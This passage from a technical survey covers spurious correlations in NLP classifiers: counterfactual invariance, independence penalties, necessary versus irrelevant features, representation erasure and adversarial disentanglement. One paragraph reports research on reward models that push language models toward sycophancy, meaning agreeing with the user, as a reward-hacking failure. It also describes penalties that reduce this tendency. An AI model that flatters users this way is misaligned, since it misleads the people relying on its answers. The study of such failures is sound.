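The invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and each value of Z occurs with at least two different labels. Any predictor that gains from using Z in the training data must then do better than the invariant one on certain combinations of Y and Z. It does worse than the invariant one when the target distribution favours the same values of Z with other labels. For example, the classifier that follows genre is 85% accurate in training but 15% accurate after the reversal.

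All these results assume that only the label and selection link the Z-free part to Z. Veitch and colleagues name this assumption as their main limitation. For example, if speakers of two dialects tend to write about different topics, enforcing independence discourages the classifier from using the topic, even though invariance to dialect does not require this.

### Why independence does not prove invariance

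An invariant predictor must pass the appropriate independence test, but a predictor can pass without being invariant, because the test compares groups of texts and invariance concerns each text individually. Suppose a classifier flags half of the tweets in each of two dialects. Translating every tweet into the other dialect might change none of its predictions, or it might change all of them. The observed predictions and dialects would be the same in both cases.

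*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independence conditions limits how often a binary prediction would change if Z changed, so this problem is general.

The same issue arose in a dispute about fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, responded with a counterexample. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with a different mean and spread in each of two groups, and each person's score is the number of standard deviations they are above or below their own group's mean. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Whether a person would keep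 their score in the other group depends on how their two possible measurements are correlated, and we cannot learn this from data because we only ever see one of them.

Parity and invariance can coincide under stronger assumptions. The original paper on the subject, *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), considers a measurement that is the sum of a group effect and an individual term. If the individual term would be the same in either group, subtracting the group effect gives both parity and invariance. Silva points out that even an experiment cannot distinguish this model from one in which the individual term changes with the group.

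A classifier can need a feature even when that feature alone is uncorrelated with the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes an artificial grammar in which positive and negative reviews can contain negations equally often, as in "isn't disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Negation alone then gives no information about sentiment. But changing "is" to "isn't" reverses a review's sentiment, so an accurate classifier has to take negation into account.

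Fawkes and Evans also challenge the first premise. They prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant predictor can use only variables that Z does not influence at all. If Z influences every variable, the only invariant predictors are those that give the same answer for every input. This is a serious objection because dialect can affect nearly any word in a tweet. However, "almost all" refers to the space of all possible probabilities, and the probabilities that describe language are unusual. Someone who had grown up with another dialect would usually still have tried to express the same message, so the message can stay the same even if most of the words change. Exact invariance would still require the classifier to recover everything it uses about the message without error. Ambiguous tweets prevent this, so approximate invariance is the more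 realistic goal for text.

Pairs of texts that differ only in Z avoid the gap between independence and invariance, because one can compare the predictions directly. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, extend this approach from classifiers to the open-ended answers of language models. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer requires. Where it does not, they trained the model to give both prompts answers of similar quality, as measured by a reward model, so harmless differences in wording do not count. The training reduced differences between the groups and preserved the overall quality of the answers. Where the difference does matter, as it can in medical advice, the model should adapt its answer.

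### Experiments with two penalties

Since independence is only a proxy, Veitch and colleagues tested whether enforcing it makes a classifier more invariant in practice. They fine-tuned BERT to minimise

cross-entropy + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. MMD is the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen class of smooth functions can produce between the two. It therefore detects differences in spread as well as in the mean. Its square can be calculated from pairs of predictions:

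MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b).

Here a and a′ are predictions for texts with Z = 0, b and b′ are predictions for texts with Z = 1, and k is a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, pairs from different groups are as similar on average as pairs from the same group, and the result is zero.

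The marginal penalty is the MMD between texts with Z = 0 and texts with Z = 1, which enforces independence over all texts. The conditional penalty is the sum of the MMDs calculated within each label, which enforces independence given Y. Other measures can serve the same purpose. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) describes a kernel measure of conditional independence that researchers have used to learn counterfactually invariant encodings, and proposes an alternative that needs a third as many regressions.

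Veitch and colleagues took Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery and kept the first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of each. They added an artificial cue by attaching one of two endings to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyyy" in others. The label was whether the review gave at least four stars. In the 13,315 training reviews, a given ending went with one rating in 70% of cases and with the other in 30%. Because the cue was artificial, they could create exact counterfactuals by swapping the endings.

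Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the task is anti-causal and the theory recommends the conditional penalty. With this penalty, swapping the endings changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only with a severe loss of accuracy on the original data. Some loss is unavoidable, as it was when the encoding of sentiment had to be independent of genre. Here, full independence from the ending would limit accuracy on the training distribution to 80%.

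**Sentiment in Amazon reviews.** The next experiments used sentiment as the unwanted factor, with one or two stars counting as negative and four or five as positive. In the causal task, the label was whether readers found the review helpful. In the anti-causal task, it was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". In both tasks, sentiment and label agreed in 30% of the training data. As a stress test, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

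The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these changes in both tasks. The marginal penalty made the classifier for the anti-causal task more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

The researchers then varied how often sentiment and label agreed in the test data. The ordinary classifiers' accuracy fell steeply as agreement rose, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance when sentiment and label agreed in 80% of cases. Models with the matching penalty did better on the shifted data and somewhat worse on data like the training data, as expected of classifiers that no longer use the shortcut.

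The helpfulness labels were partly artificial. To create the correlation, the researchers set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so a positive and a negative review with the same number of votes could get different labels. These thresholds may not satisfy the additivity condition of Theorem 4.2. The improvement therefore suggests that the method can work outside the theorem's conditions, but it shows little about how such correlations arise on real websites.

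MNLI contains a naturally occurring correlation between negation words and labels. Crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, which makes the task anti-causal. Z was the presence of a negation word, a proxy for the writer's decision to use negation. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy over the six groups and only slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, which is perfectly invariant but reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

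### Choosing the penalty

To apply the theory, a developer has to know how the data was generated. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves that no single independence condition is right for every kind of shift. The paper also reports a test on images of handwritten digits in which colour was correlated with the label and rotation varied independently of it. Standard training reached 25% accuracy on a new combination of colours and rotations, where random guessing would give 50%. Training with a marginal penalty reached 24%, and training with a conditional penalty reached 32%. A method that chose an independence condition for each attribute, based on the attribute's causal relation to the label, reached 54%. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the two simpler penalties compared training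 sources rather than colours or rotations.

Kaur and colleagues also show that in general the data alone are not enough to determine whether an association comes from confounding, selection or an effect of the label on the attribute, so someone has to supply this knowledge.

It is easy to choose the wrong penalty. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to reward models. Their causal graph implies the marginal penalty, but in their test the conditional penalty did more to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. In their training data, the sentence "Yes, you are right." came before the preferred answer in 80% of cases and before the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained language models with the resulting reward models and counted the test questions for which all 50 sampled answers contained the sentence. The share was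 93% with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the marginal penalty and 20% with the conditional penalty.

The conditional penalty did best, although it did not follow from the graph. This may be because the researchers added the sentence according to which answer was preferred, so the label influenced the unwanted factor. For this structure, Kaur and colleagues derive independence given the label. The experiment may therefore support the theory even though it contradicts the graph.

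In the same paper, no method was consistently best on sentiment. On film reviews that mentioned a concept the researchers had linked to positive labels, such as music or acting, average accuracy was 74% with the ordinary reward model, 88% with the marginal penalty and 58% with the conditional penalty. On similar shoe reviews, it was 67% with the ordinary model, 65% with the marginal penalty and 82% with the conditional penalty.

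Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend the theory to more ways in which data can become biased. They assume that the association is purely spurious and that no causal effects happen to cancel out exactly. Under these assumptions, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies a particular fairness criterion:

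| Source of bias | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|
| The protected attribute distorts the recorded label | Demographic parity |
| The label and the attribute affect who enters the data | Equalized odds |
| The inputs and the attribute affect who enters the data | Calibration |

Calibration here means that among people with the same prediction, the label is equally common in each group. The assumption about cancelling effects makes a necessary condition sufficient as well, so it rules out the kind of case that Fawkes and Evans describe.

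In a test on income data with a simulated protected attribute, a counterfactually fair predictor came within 0.005 of satisfying the matching criterion in each case, and missed the other two criteria by 0.08 to 0.82. The gains in accuracy on unbiased data were small. With distorted labels, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.0% on unbiased data but fell from 82.8% to 77.0% on biased data. With one kind of selection, accuracy on unbiased data rose by about one point, and with the other it did not rise.

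For dialect and toxicity, even the direction of cause and effect is debatable. If toxicity means that the writer intended to insult someone, the intention comes before the text and the task is anti-causal. Zhang and colleagues evaluate their toxicity classifiers by equalized odds, which fits this reading. But annotators assigned the labels after reading the finished tweets, and Sap and colleagues found that information about the dialect changed annotators' judgements. This resembles the case of distorted labels in Anthis and Veitch, where demographic parity is the matching criterion. Equalized odds would compare tweets with the same recorded label, even though dialect has already influenced those labels.

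## When the unwanted factor is part of the meaning

The argument for separation assumes that Z does not affect part of the text. For a classifier to work, that part must also be enough to determine the label. This is plausible when Z is the name of a film's director, because "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever made the film. But it is false when Z is negation and the task is inference. Given the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction. If we blank out "not", we can no longer determine the label.

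*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses these two examples to divide spurious features into irrelevant ones, such as the director's name, and necessary ones, such as "not". A necessary feature helps to determine the label but cannot determine it alone. In a talk that covers this work, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022) describes irrelevant features as disentangled from the features that determine the label, and necessary features as part of them.

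A word can correlate with the label both because of its meaning and because of how the dataset was written. In MNLI, many hypotheses contradict the premise because they contain "not", but crowdworkers also often wrote contradictions by negating true sentences, which made the correlation stronger than the task requires.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues make the distinction precise with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let xᵢ be a feature of a text, such as the word in a certain position, and let Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) be the label the text would have if we set the feature to xᵢ. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

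PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y, rest of the text )

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y, rest of the text ).

For PN, we take a text that has both the feature and the label, replace the feature with something else that fits, and ask how often the label changes. For PS, we take a text that has neither, add the feature, and ask how often the label appears.

Take the premise "I love dogs" and the hypothesis "I don't love dogs", a contradiction from He's talk. Suppose that the words that could replace "don't" are "do", "really", "still" and "never", all equally likely. The contradiction disappears with every word except "never", so PN is 3/4. To calculate PS, we add "don't" to hypotheses that do not contradict the premise:

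| Hypothesis | Label | With "don't" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I love dogs | Entailment | I don't love dogs | Contradiction |
| I love cats | Neutral | I don't love cats | Neutral |
| You love dogs | Neutral | You don't love dogs | Neutral |

PS is 1 in the first context and 0 in the other two, so it averages 1/3. Adding "don't" to "I fear dogs" even removes a contradiction. Both probabilities are zero for the director's name in the Spielberg review.

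Joshi and colleagues estimated PN on real data by having a language model fill in replacements in 20 randomly chosen examples and labelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for an added "!!". The sample is small, but the gap between "!!" and the other two features is large. Word overlap has a high PN because changing a shared word usually changes the meaning. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor paid the guard".

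Both probabilities depend on the context. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", the film's name matters a lot. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, averaged over contexts. They concede that this makes almost every feature in language somewhat spurious, because context can nearly always override it. How a model should treat a spurious feature then depends on the feature's PN.

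### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, had proposed a stricter standard that does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label:

p(y | xᵢ) is the same for every label y, for every feature xᵢ.

Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews, but they are concerned with machines that understand how language expresses sentiment.

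They also show how easily such correlations arise. Suppose there are two labels and whoever collects the data discards a fraction r of the examples that pair a word with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with the other label is 1/(2 − r). Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce this bias but makes it easier to detect. Under a strict threshold of five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if it appears with one label at least 75% of the time. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 52.5% is enough, and discarding about one in ten of the mismatched examples produces that share.

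In SNLI, an older inference corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs, Gardner and colleagues found such artifacts even for "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label. A model trained on SNLI learned these correlations. When given a single word as its whole input, it assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the words most strongly associated with that label than for the least associated ones. The effect may differ in full sentences, since one-word inputs are unnatural.

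*Informativeness and Invariance* tests this standard against counterfactual invariance in the artificial grammar mentioned earlier. Each review names a food and describes it, such as "the pizza was great". The grammar produces positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each. A pizza review is positive with probability (1 + α)/2. Setting α = 0.7 gives the same shares as the film reviews in the worked example, with pizza in place of drama, so the food predicts the sentiment 85% of the time. But swapping the food never changes the sentiment, so a feature can be informative even though the label is invariant to it.

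The reverse also happens, as in the earlier example of negations that are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Making the adjectives uninformative as well is much harder. If 90% of the reviews of each kind contain no negation, a favourable adjective occurs in 90% of the positive reviews but only 10% of the negative ones. Negation and adjectives are both uninformative only if exactly half the reviews of each kind contain a negation, which is unlikely in real reviews. Neither criterion gives a reason to treat "isn't" differently from "disappointing", and the paper concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

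Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words leaves some spurious correlations in place, while balancing everything also removes useful information. Suppose a training set has four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word occurs equally often with each label, but a model can memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good". If the pairs are balanced too, "not good" is positive as often as it is negative, so a model cannot learn its sentiment from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because most texts leave much of the context unstated.

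### Erasing the factor

If a necessary feature helps determine the label, removing it from the encoding should damage the classifier. Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT whose encodings have 1,024 numbers. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to a quarter of the MNLI examples, 90% of them neutral, and their necessary feature was word overlap. They fine-tuned the model on subsets in which the feature was independent of the label, then applied iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe for the feature and removes the direction the probe uses.

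Removing "!!" did not significantly affect accuracy on the inference task. When word overlap was removed, the probe's accuracy and task accuracy both fell sharply after about 300 steps. Task accuracy fell most on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. The shortcut fails on these pairs, so erasure most harmed the group it was supposed to help. Removing as many directions for "!!" did little damage, so the number of steps alone does not explain the loss. When negation was removed, accuracy fell less at first and then dropped suddenly.

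A newer erasure method gives a similar picture, though not for every encoder. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose possible shortcuts and kept those that a classifier demonstrably used. They then erased these features from the encodings with LEACE, which removes linearly readable information in one step. With BERT, the results depended on the features:

| Task | Features erased | Result |
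|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | Mainly word overlap and negation | Accuracy fell by about 15 points |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | Sentiment words | Accuracy fell from 92% to 72% |
| Toxicity (CivilComments) | Mainly mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation | Worst-group accuracy rose from 59% to 65% |

The sentiment words were a deliberate exception, because the tests had shown that BERT did not depend on them. Ravuru and Srivastava describe overlap and negation as "logically independent" of the inference relation. The loss on MNLI is easier to explain if Joshi and colleagues are right that the label partly depends on these features. But RoBERTa lost only about 2 points on SNLI, while BERT lost about 17. This may be partly because only six features passed the tests for RoBERTa, compared with nine for BERT, so there was less to erase.

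### Balancing the data and reading the encoding

Developers can also leave the encoding unchanged and break the correlation in the training data. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs with high word overlap, with all three labels equally common. Its accuracy was much lower on pairs with low overlap, especially for entailment, even though overlap did not predict the label in training. In the same experiment with "!!", accuracy differed little between examples with and without it.

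The likely reason is that the two groups of pairs require different skills. With high overlap, recognising entailment may only require knowing a synonym, as when "the whole week" becomes "the entire week". With low overlap, it may require knowing something about the world, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Balancing removes the incentive to rely on overlap but does not teach the model the missing skill.

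It does not remove overlap from the encoding either. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the encodings of debiased models often reveal the shortcut more clearly. They fine-tuned BERT with several methods that use a weak model to pick up the shortcut and make the main model concentrate on the examples the weak model gets wrong. They measured how easily a linear probe could read the shortcut using compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without the encoding divided by the number needed with it. A compression of 1 means the encoding doesn't help, and higher values mean the probe can read the feature more easily.

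For word overlap in MNLI, compression was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after standard fine-tuning, and 3.6 to 4.9 in the eight debiased models. All eight also did better on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads, getting 53% to 75% correct, compared with 39% after standard fine-tuning. More robust models tended to have more readable shortcuts in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, all except negation in MNLI. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and two debiased models trained on SNLI became more robust while overlap became harder to read. But compression rose when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one of the debiasing methods step by step. Nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, became only slightly more readable on average, if at all.

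Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that unbiased predictions are poor evidence of unbiased encodings, but they also suggest that the extra information may help the model to generalise. Joshi and colleagues offer an explanation along these lines. To judge a sentence correctly, a model has to combine negation with the words around it, and a probe that finds "not good" in the encoding has also found "not". If so, an irrelevant feature should behave differently. They compared compression for three features in RoBERTa-large:

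| Training | Word overlap | Negation | Added "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the data | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

Mendelson and Belinkov's methods included debiased focal loss and product of experts. No method made overlap or negation harder to extract from the representations. Subsampling and group DRO, which trains for the group with the highest loss, made "!!" much harder to extract, while debiased focal loss and product of experts barely affected it. The contrast between "!!" and the other two features therefore depends on the debiasing method. Even after subsampling, a probe detected "!!" with 98% accuracy.

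Joshi and colleagues found cleaner support in an artificial task, for which they trained small networks on sequences of ten symbols. In one version, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols were identical. In the other, a certain symbol anywhere in the sequence reversed the label. As they weakened the correlation between this symbol and the label, the symbol became harder to read where it was irrelevant, but stayed easy to read where it was necessary, even when it was uncorrelated with the label.

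For necessary features, then, leakage is a misleading measure of robustness. A good inference model should let a probe find negation.

### What challenge sets measure

Necessary features also complicate testing. To check whether a classifier relies on a director's name, researchers can change the name and see whether the prediction changes. Changing "not" should change the prediction, so they instead keep the feature fixed and vary the rest of the text to produce different labels. The new text adds features that the classifier may not handle correctly.

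Joshi and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of HANS pairs without entailment, but on 93.6% of MNLI pairs without entailment in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. For BERT, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of the errors on it may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap. The MNLI results may understate reliance on overlap, because when a hypothesis repeats the premise and adds "not", a model can get the right answer from the negation.

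Recent results also suggest that grammar matters. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven models that assign probabilities to fixed answers without writing text. The two models with fewer than a billion parameters scored 81% to 99% on the HANS pairs built on word overlap and 85% to 87% on those where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. But they scored 16% to 21% when the hypothesis was a complete grammatical unit of the premise and did not follow from it. In all these pairs, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, so overlap alone cannot explain the difference.

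### Which factors can still be separated

Defenders of separation can accept these results and limit their aim to irrelevant factors. A reviewer's age or the names of a film's actors should not affect how a classifier labels a review's sentiment, and removing them should do little harm. Veitch and colleagues' worst-case guarantee is similarly limited, since it requires a purely spurious association. Joshi and colleagues consider such associations less common in language tasks than necessary features.

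Whether a comment is toxic can depend on whom it is about, which can make it hard to decide whether identity mentions are irrelevant, even though erasing them helped the worst-performing group in CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two sets of features for debiasing with product of experts, one made up mostly of identity mentions and the other of insults. The model debiased with identity mentions was more accurate on harmless comments about each of eight groups, but less accurate on toxic comments about every group. They interpret this as a trade-off in which weakening the link between identity and toxicity reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more abuse aimed at those groups.

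Dialect is contested for the same reason. If it only indicates who wrote a tweet, it is irrelevant to whether the tweet is toxic. But when a word is an insult in one community and friendly in another, the PN of dialect is above zero, and a classifier that ignored dialect would misjudge some tweets.

Conditional independence is a weaker requirement that avoids part of the problem. It requires only that predictions be independent of negation among pairs with the same label. A classifier that always gave the correct inference label would meet this requirement, since its predictions for those pairs would all be the same. It would violate counterfactual invariance to "not", however, because removing the word often changes the correct label. Conditional independence therefore allows a classifier to use a necessary feature as long as it uses it correctly. This may be why the conditional penalty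 of Veitch and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy on MNLI, where negation is relevant to the label.

Rewriting an active sentence as a passive with the same meaning does not affect inference, but changing only the verb form reverses who did what to whom. The encoder therefore has to use syntax to work out the meaning. A separate semantic part of the representation can leave out whether the sentence is active or passive, but it must keep each person's role.

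Even a perfect separation of this kind would not remove the overlap shortcut, because two sentences can overlap in meaning as much as in words. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) considers inference models that receive graphs of who did what to whom instead of sentences. The graphs for "The judge advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" contain the same people and the same action, and differ only in the links between them. The paper suggests that a model could learn to count the shared elements and ignore the links, which would be the same shortcut applied to graphs.

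## Training an encoder to keep two factors apart

To keep the main label Y and an unwanted factor Z in separate parts of an encoding, developers add terms to the training loss. It is easy to train each part to predict its own factor. It is harder to keep each factor out of the other part, and the methods differ mainly in how they attempt this and in the supervision they need:

| Method | Supervision |
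|---|---|
| Autoencoder with prediction and adversarial losses | Labels for one factor and a stand-in for the other, such as the words of the text |
| Gradient reversal | Labels for Y and Z |
| Bounds on mutual information | Labels for at least one factor |
| Triplets | Texts that agree on one factor and differ on the other, built from labels or paraphrases |
| Causal fine-tuning | Labels for Y and an unchanged copy of the pretrained model |

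### An autoencoder with two parts

John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2018), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, wanted to change the sentiment of reviews without changing their subject. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct each sentence from an encoding with two parts, a style part s of 8 numbers, meant for sentiment, and a content part c of 128 numbers, meant for everything else. A sentiment classifier would read only s.

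In the variational version, the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder works from a random sample. The basic loss is

J_AE = −E log p(x | s, c) + λ KL( q(s, c | x) ‖ p(s, c) ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the encodings close to a standard normal distribution, which makes it easier to generate fluent sentences from new combinations of s and c. Neither term gives the encoder a reason to put sentiment in s, so John and colleagues added four small classifiers:

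| Classifier reads | Classifier predicts | Training pushes the encoder towards | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Sentiment | Accurate predictions | 10 |
| c | Sentiment | Maximally uncertain predictions | 1 |
| c | Content words | Accurate predictions | 3 |
| s | Content words | Maximally uncertain predictions | 0.03 |

The two classifiers that read the "wrong" part are adversaries. For each batch of sentences, training first improves the adversaries with the encoder fixed, then updates the encoder, the decoder and the other two classifiers with the adversaries fixed. The encoder is trained to make the adversaries uncertain, as measured by the entropy of their predictions, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. Training the encoder to make them wrong would be less suitable, because reversing the answers of an adversary that is always wrong would reveal the sentiment.

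Nobody has labels for "content", so John and colleagues used the words of each sentence as a substitute, leaving out very common words and words on a published list of sentiment terms. The method therefore needs both labels and a word list for the factor being separated from content. Such a list is harder to draw up for dialect or genre, which can affect nearly any word.

On Yelp reviews, a classifier predicted sentiment with 97% accuracy from s and 70% from the content part, c. Always guessing the more common label gives 60%. John and colleagues describe c as only slightly better than guessing, but that description is less convincing for their Amazon reviews, where c gave 69% and guessing 51%. These figures are for the variational version, and the training and test reviews came from the same source.

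### Gradient reversal

A simpler design keeps a single encoding and tries to remove Z from it. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, developed it for images, where Z was the collection an image came from. An adversary predicts Z from the encoding, and the encoder learns to help the main classifier and hinder the adversary. If θ_f, θ_y and θ_z are the weights of the encoder, the main classifier and the adversary, L_y and L_z are the two prediction losses, and μ is the step size, each training step makes these changes:

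θ_f ← θ_f − μ ( ∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_z/∂θ_f )

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_z ← θ_z − μ ∂L_z/∂θ_z

The minus sign before λ is the only difference from ordinary two-task training. Ganin and Lempitsky implement it with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the encoding on unchanged but multiplies the training signal by −λ on its way back to the encoder. Standard software can then train all three components at once. The adversary can also learn from texts without a main label, as long as their Z is known.

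Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether this removes information about the authors of tweets. Their main tasks were to predict sentiment, which they inferred from emojis, and to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the author's race, gender or age gave no information about the main label. During training the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which suggests success. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary:

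| Main task | Attribute | Leakage without adversary | Leakage with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The probe used the same tweets as the adversary, and its accuracy in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7% when Elazar and Goldberg applied it to new tweets. The race labels were estimates from an earlier model that used the user's location and words, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only the tweets for which it was confident. They call this an extreme case, because the language is bound to predict such labels well. But the labels for gender and age came from people who looked at the users' profiles, and these attributes leaked too.

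An adversary can score at chance level while information remains in the encoding, because the encoder keeps changing as the adversary trains. The encoder only needs to defeat the current adversary, whereas a probe trained afterwards can be trained at length on a fixed encoding. Elazar and Goldberg found that the leftover information came partly from rare words, which may have occurred too seldom in training for the encoder to neutralise them. Larger adversaries helped in some settings but not others. Using five adversaries at once reduced race leakage in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn the main task. *BLIND* (2022) reports that adversarial training was "highly unstable and impractical", and later theoretical work proved that adversarial removal can fail even under favourable conditions.

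When Y and Z are correlated, adversarial training also conflicts with accuracy, as in the film review example, because a perfect adversary would force the encoding to be independent of Z over all texts. Elazar and Goldberg ran the sentiment task on unbalanced data as well, and their adversarially trained classifier scored 76.8%. If the split was 80 to 20, as in their example, its predictions must still have depended on race, because no classifier whose predictions are independent of race can be more than 70% accurate on such data. Giving the adversary the main label as an input too would avoid the conflict, because the encoder would then only have to remove information about Z that the label doesn't already provide.

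### Bounds on mutual information

Researchers can try to minimise the mutual information between the two parts directly, instead of using an adversary. Mutual information is hard to calculate for long vectors, so they minimise an estimate of it.

Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, show what is wrong with using the adversary's error as this estimate. For any adversary,

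I(h; Z) ≥ H(Z) − CE,

where H(Z) is the entropy of the unwanted factor and CE is the adversary's cross-entropy loss. Making the adversary worse lowers the right-hand side, but the true value on the left can stay where it is. Suppose that the encoding records genre perfectly and that both genres are equally common, so that the mutual information is 1 bit. An adversary that gives each genre a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit, and the bound is zero. This matches what Elazar and Goldberg observed. The adversary's loss also has no upper limit, so a large λ can make the adversarial term overwhelm the main task.

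An upper bound is safer, because pushing it down to zero forces the mutual information to zero as well. Cheng, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, derive one for a style part s and a content part c. For a batch of M sentences it is the average over j of

R_j = log p(s_j | c_j) − (1/M) Σ_k log p(s_j | c_k).

The first term measures how well a sentence's content part predicts its own style part. The second measures how well the content parts of all the sentences in the batch predict that same style part. If style and content are independent, the choice of content part makes no difference, and the two terms are equal on average.

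For the encoding of film reviews that records sentiment in one part and genre in the other, the first term averages −0.61 and the second, in a large batch, −1.49, using logarithms to base 2. The bound is therefore 0.88 bits, although the parts share only 0.39 bits. A bound this loose can still guide training, but it is a poor measure of how much information the parts share.

The probability p(s | c) is unknown, so Cheng and colleagues train a small network to approximate it. Each training step has three parts:

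1. The encoder produces s and c for every sentence in the batch.
2. The small network learns to predict s from c.
3. The encoder changes so as to reduce the average R_j, with one randomly chosen sentence standing in for the sum over k.

Other terms in the loss train s to predict the style label and c to let a decoder reconstruct the sentence. The method needs style labels but not the word list that John and colleagues use. On Yelp reviews, the maximum mean discrepancy between the content parts of positive and negative sentences was 0.010, compared with 0.051 without the upper bound and 0.031 with the method of John and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues evaluated the encodings by generating and rewriting text, and did not test a classifier on shifted data.

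The approximation has a cost. Once a trained network replaces the true p(s | c), the formula may no longer be an upper bound. Colombo and colleagues add a term that corrects for this error. In their method, a classifier q predicts Z from the encoding h, and

I(h; Z) ≤ E[ −log q̄(Z) ] + E[ log q(Z | h) ] + D( p(h, Z) ‖ p(h) q(Z | h) ),

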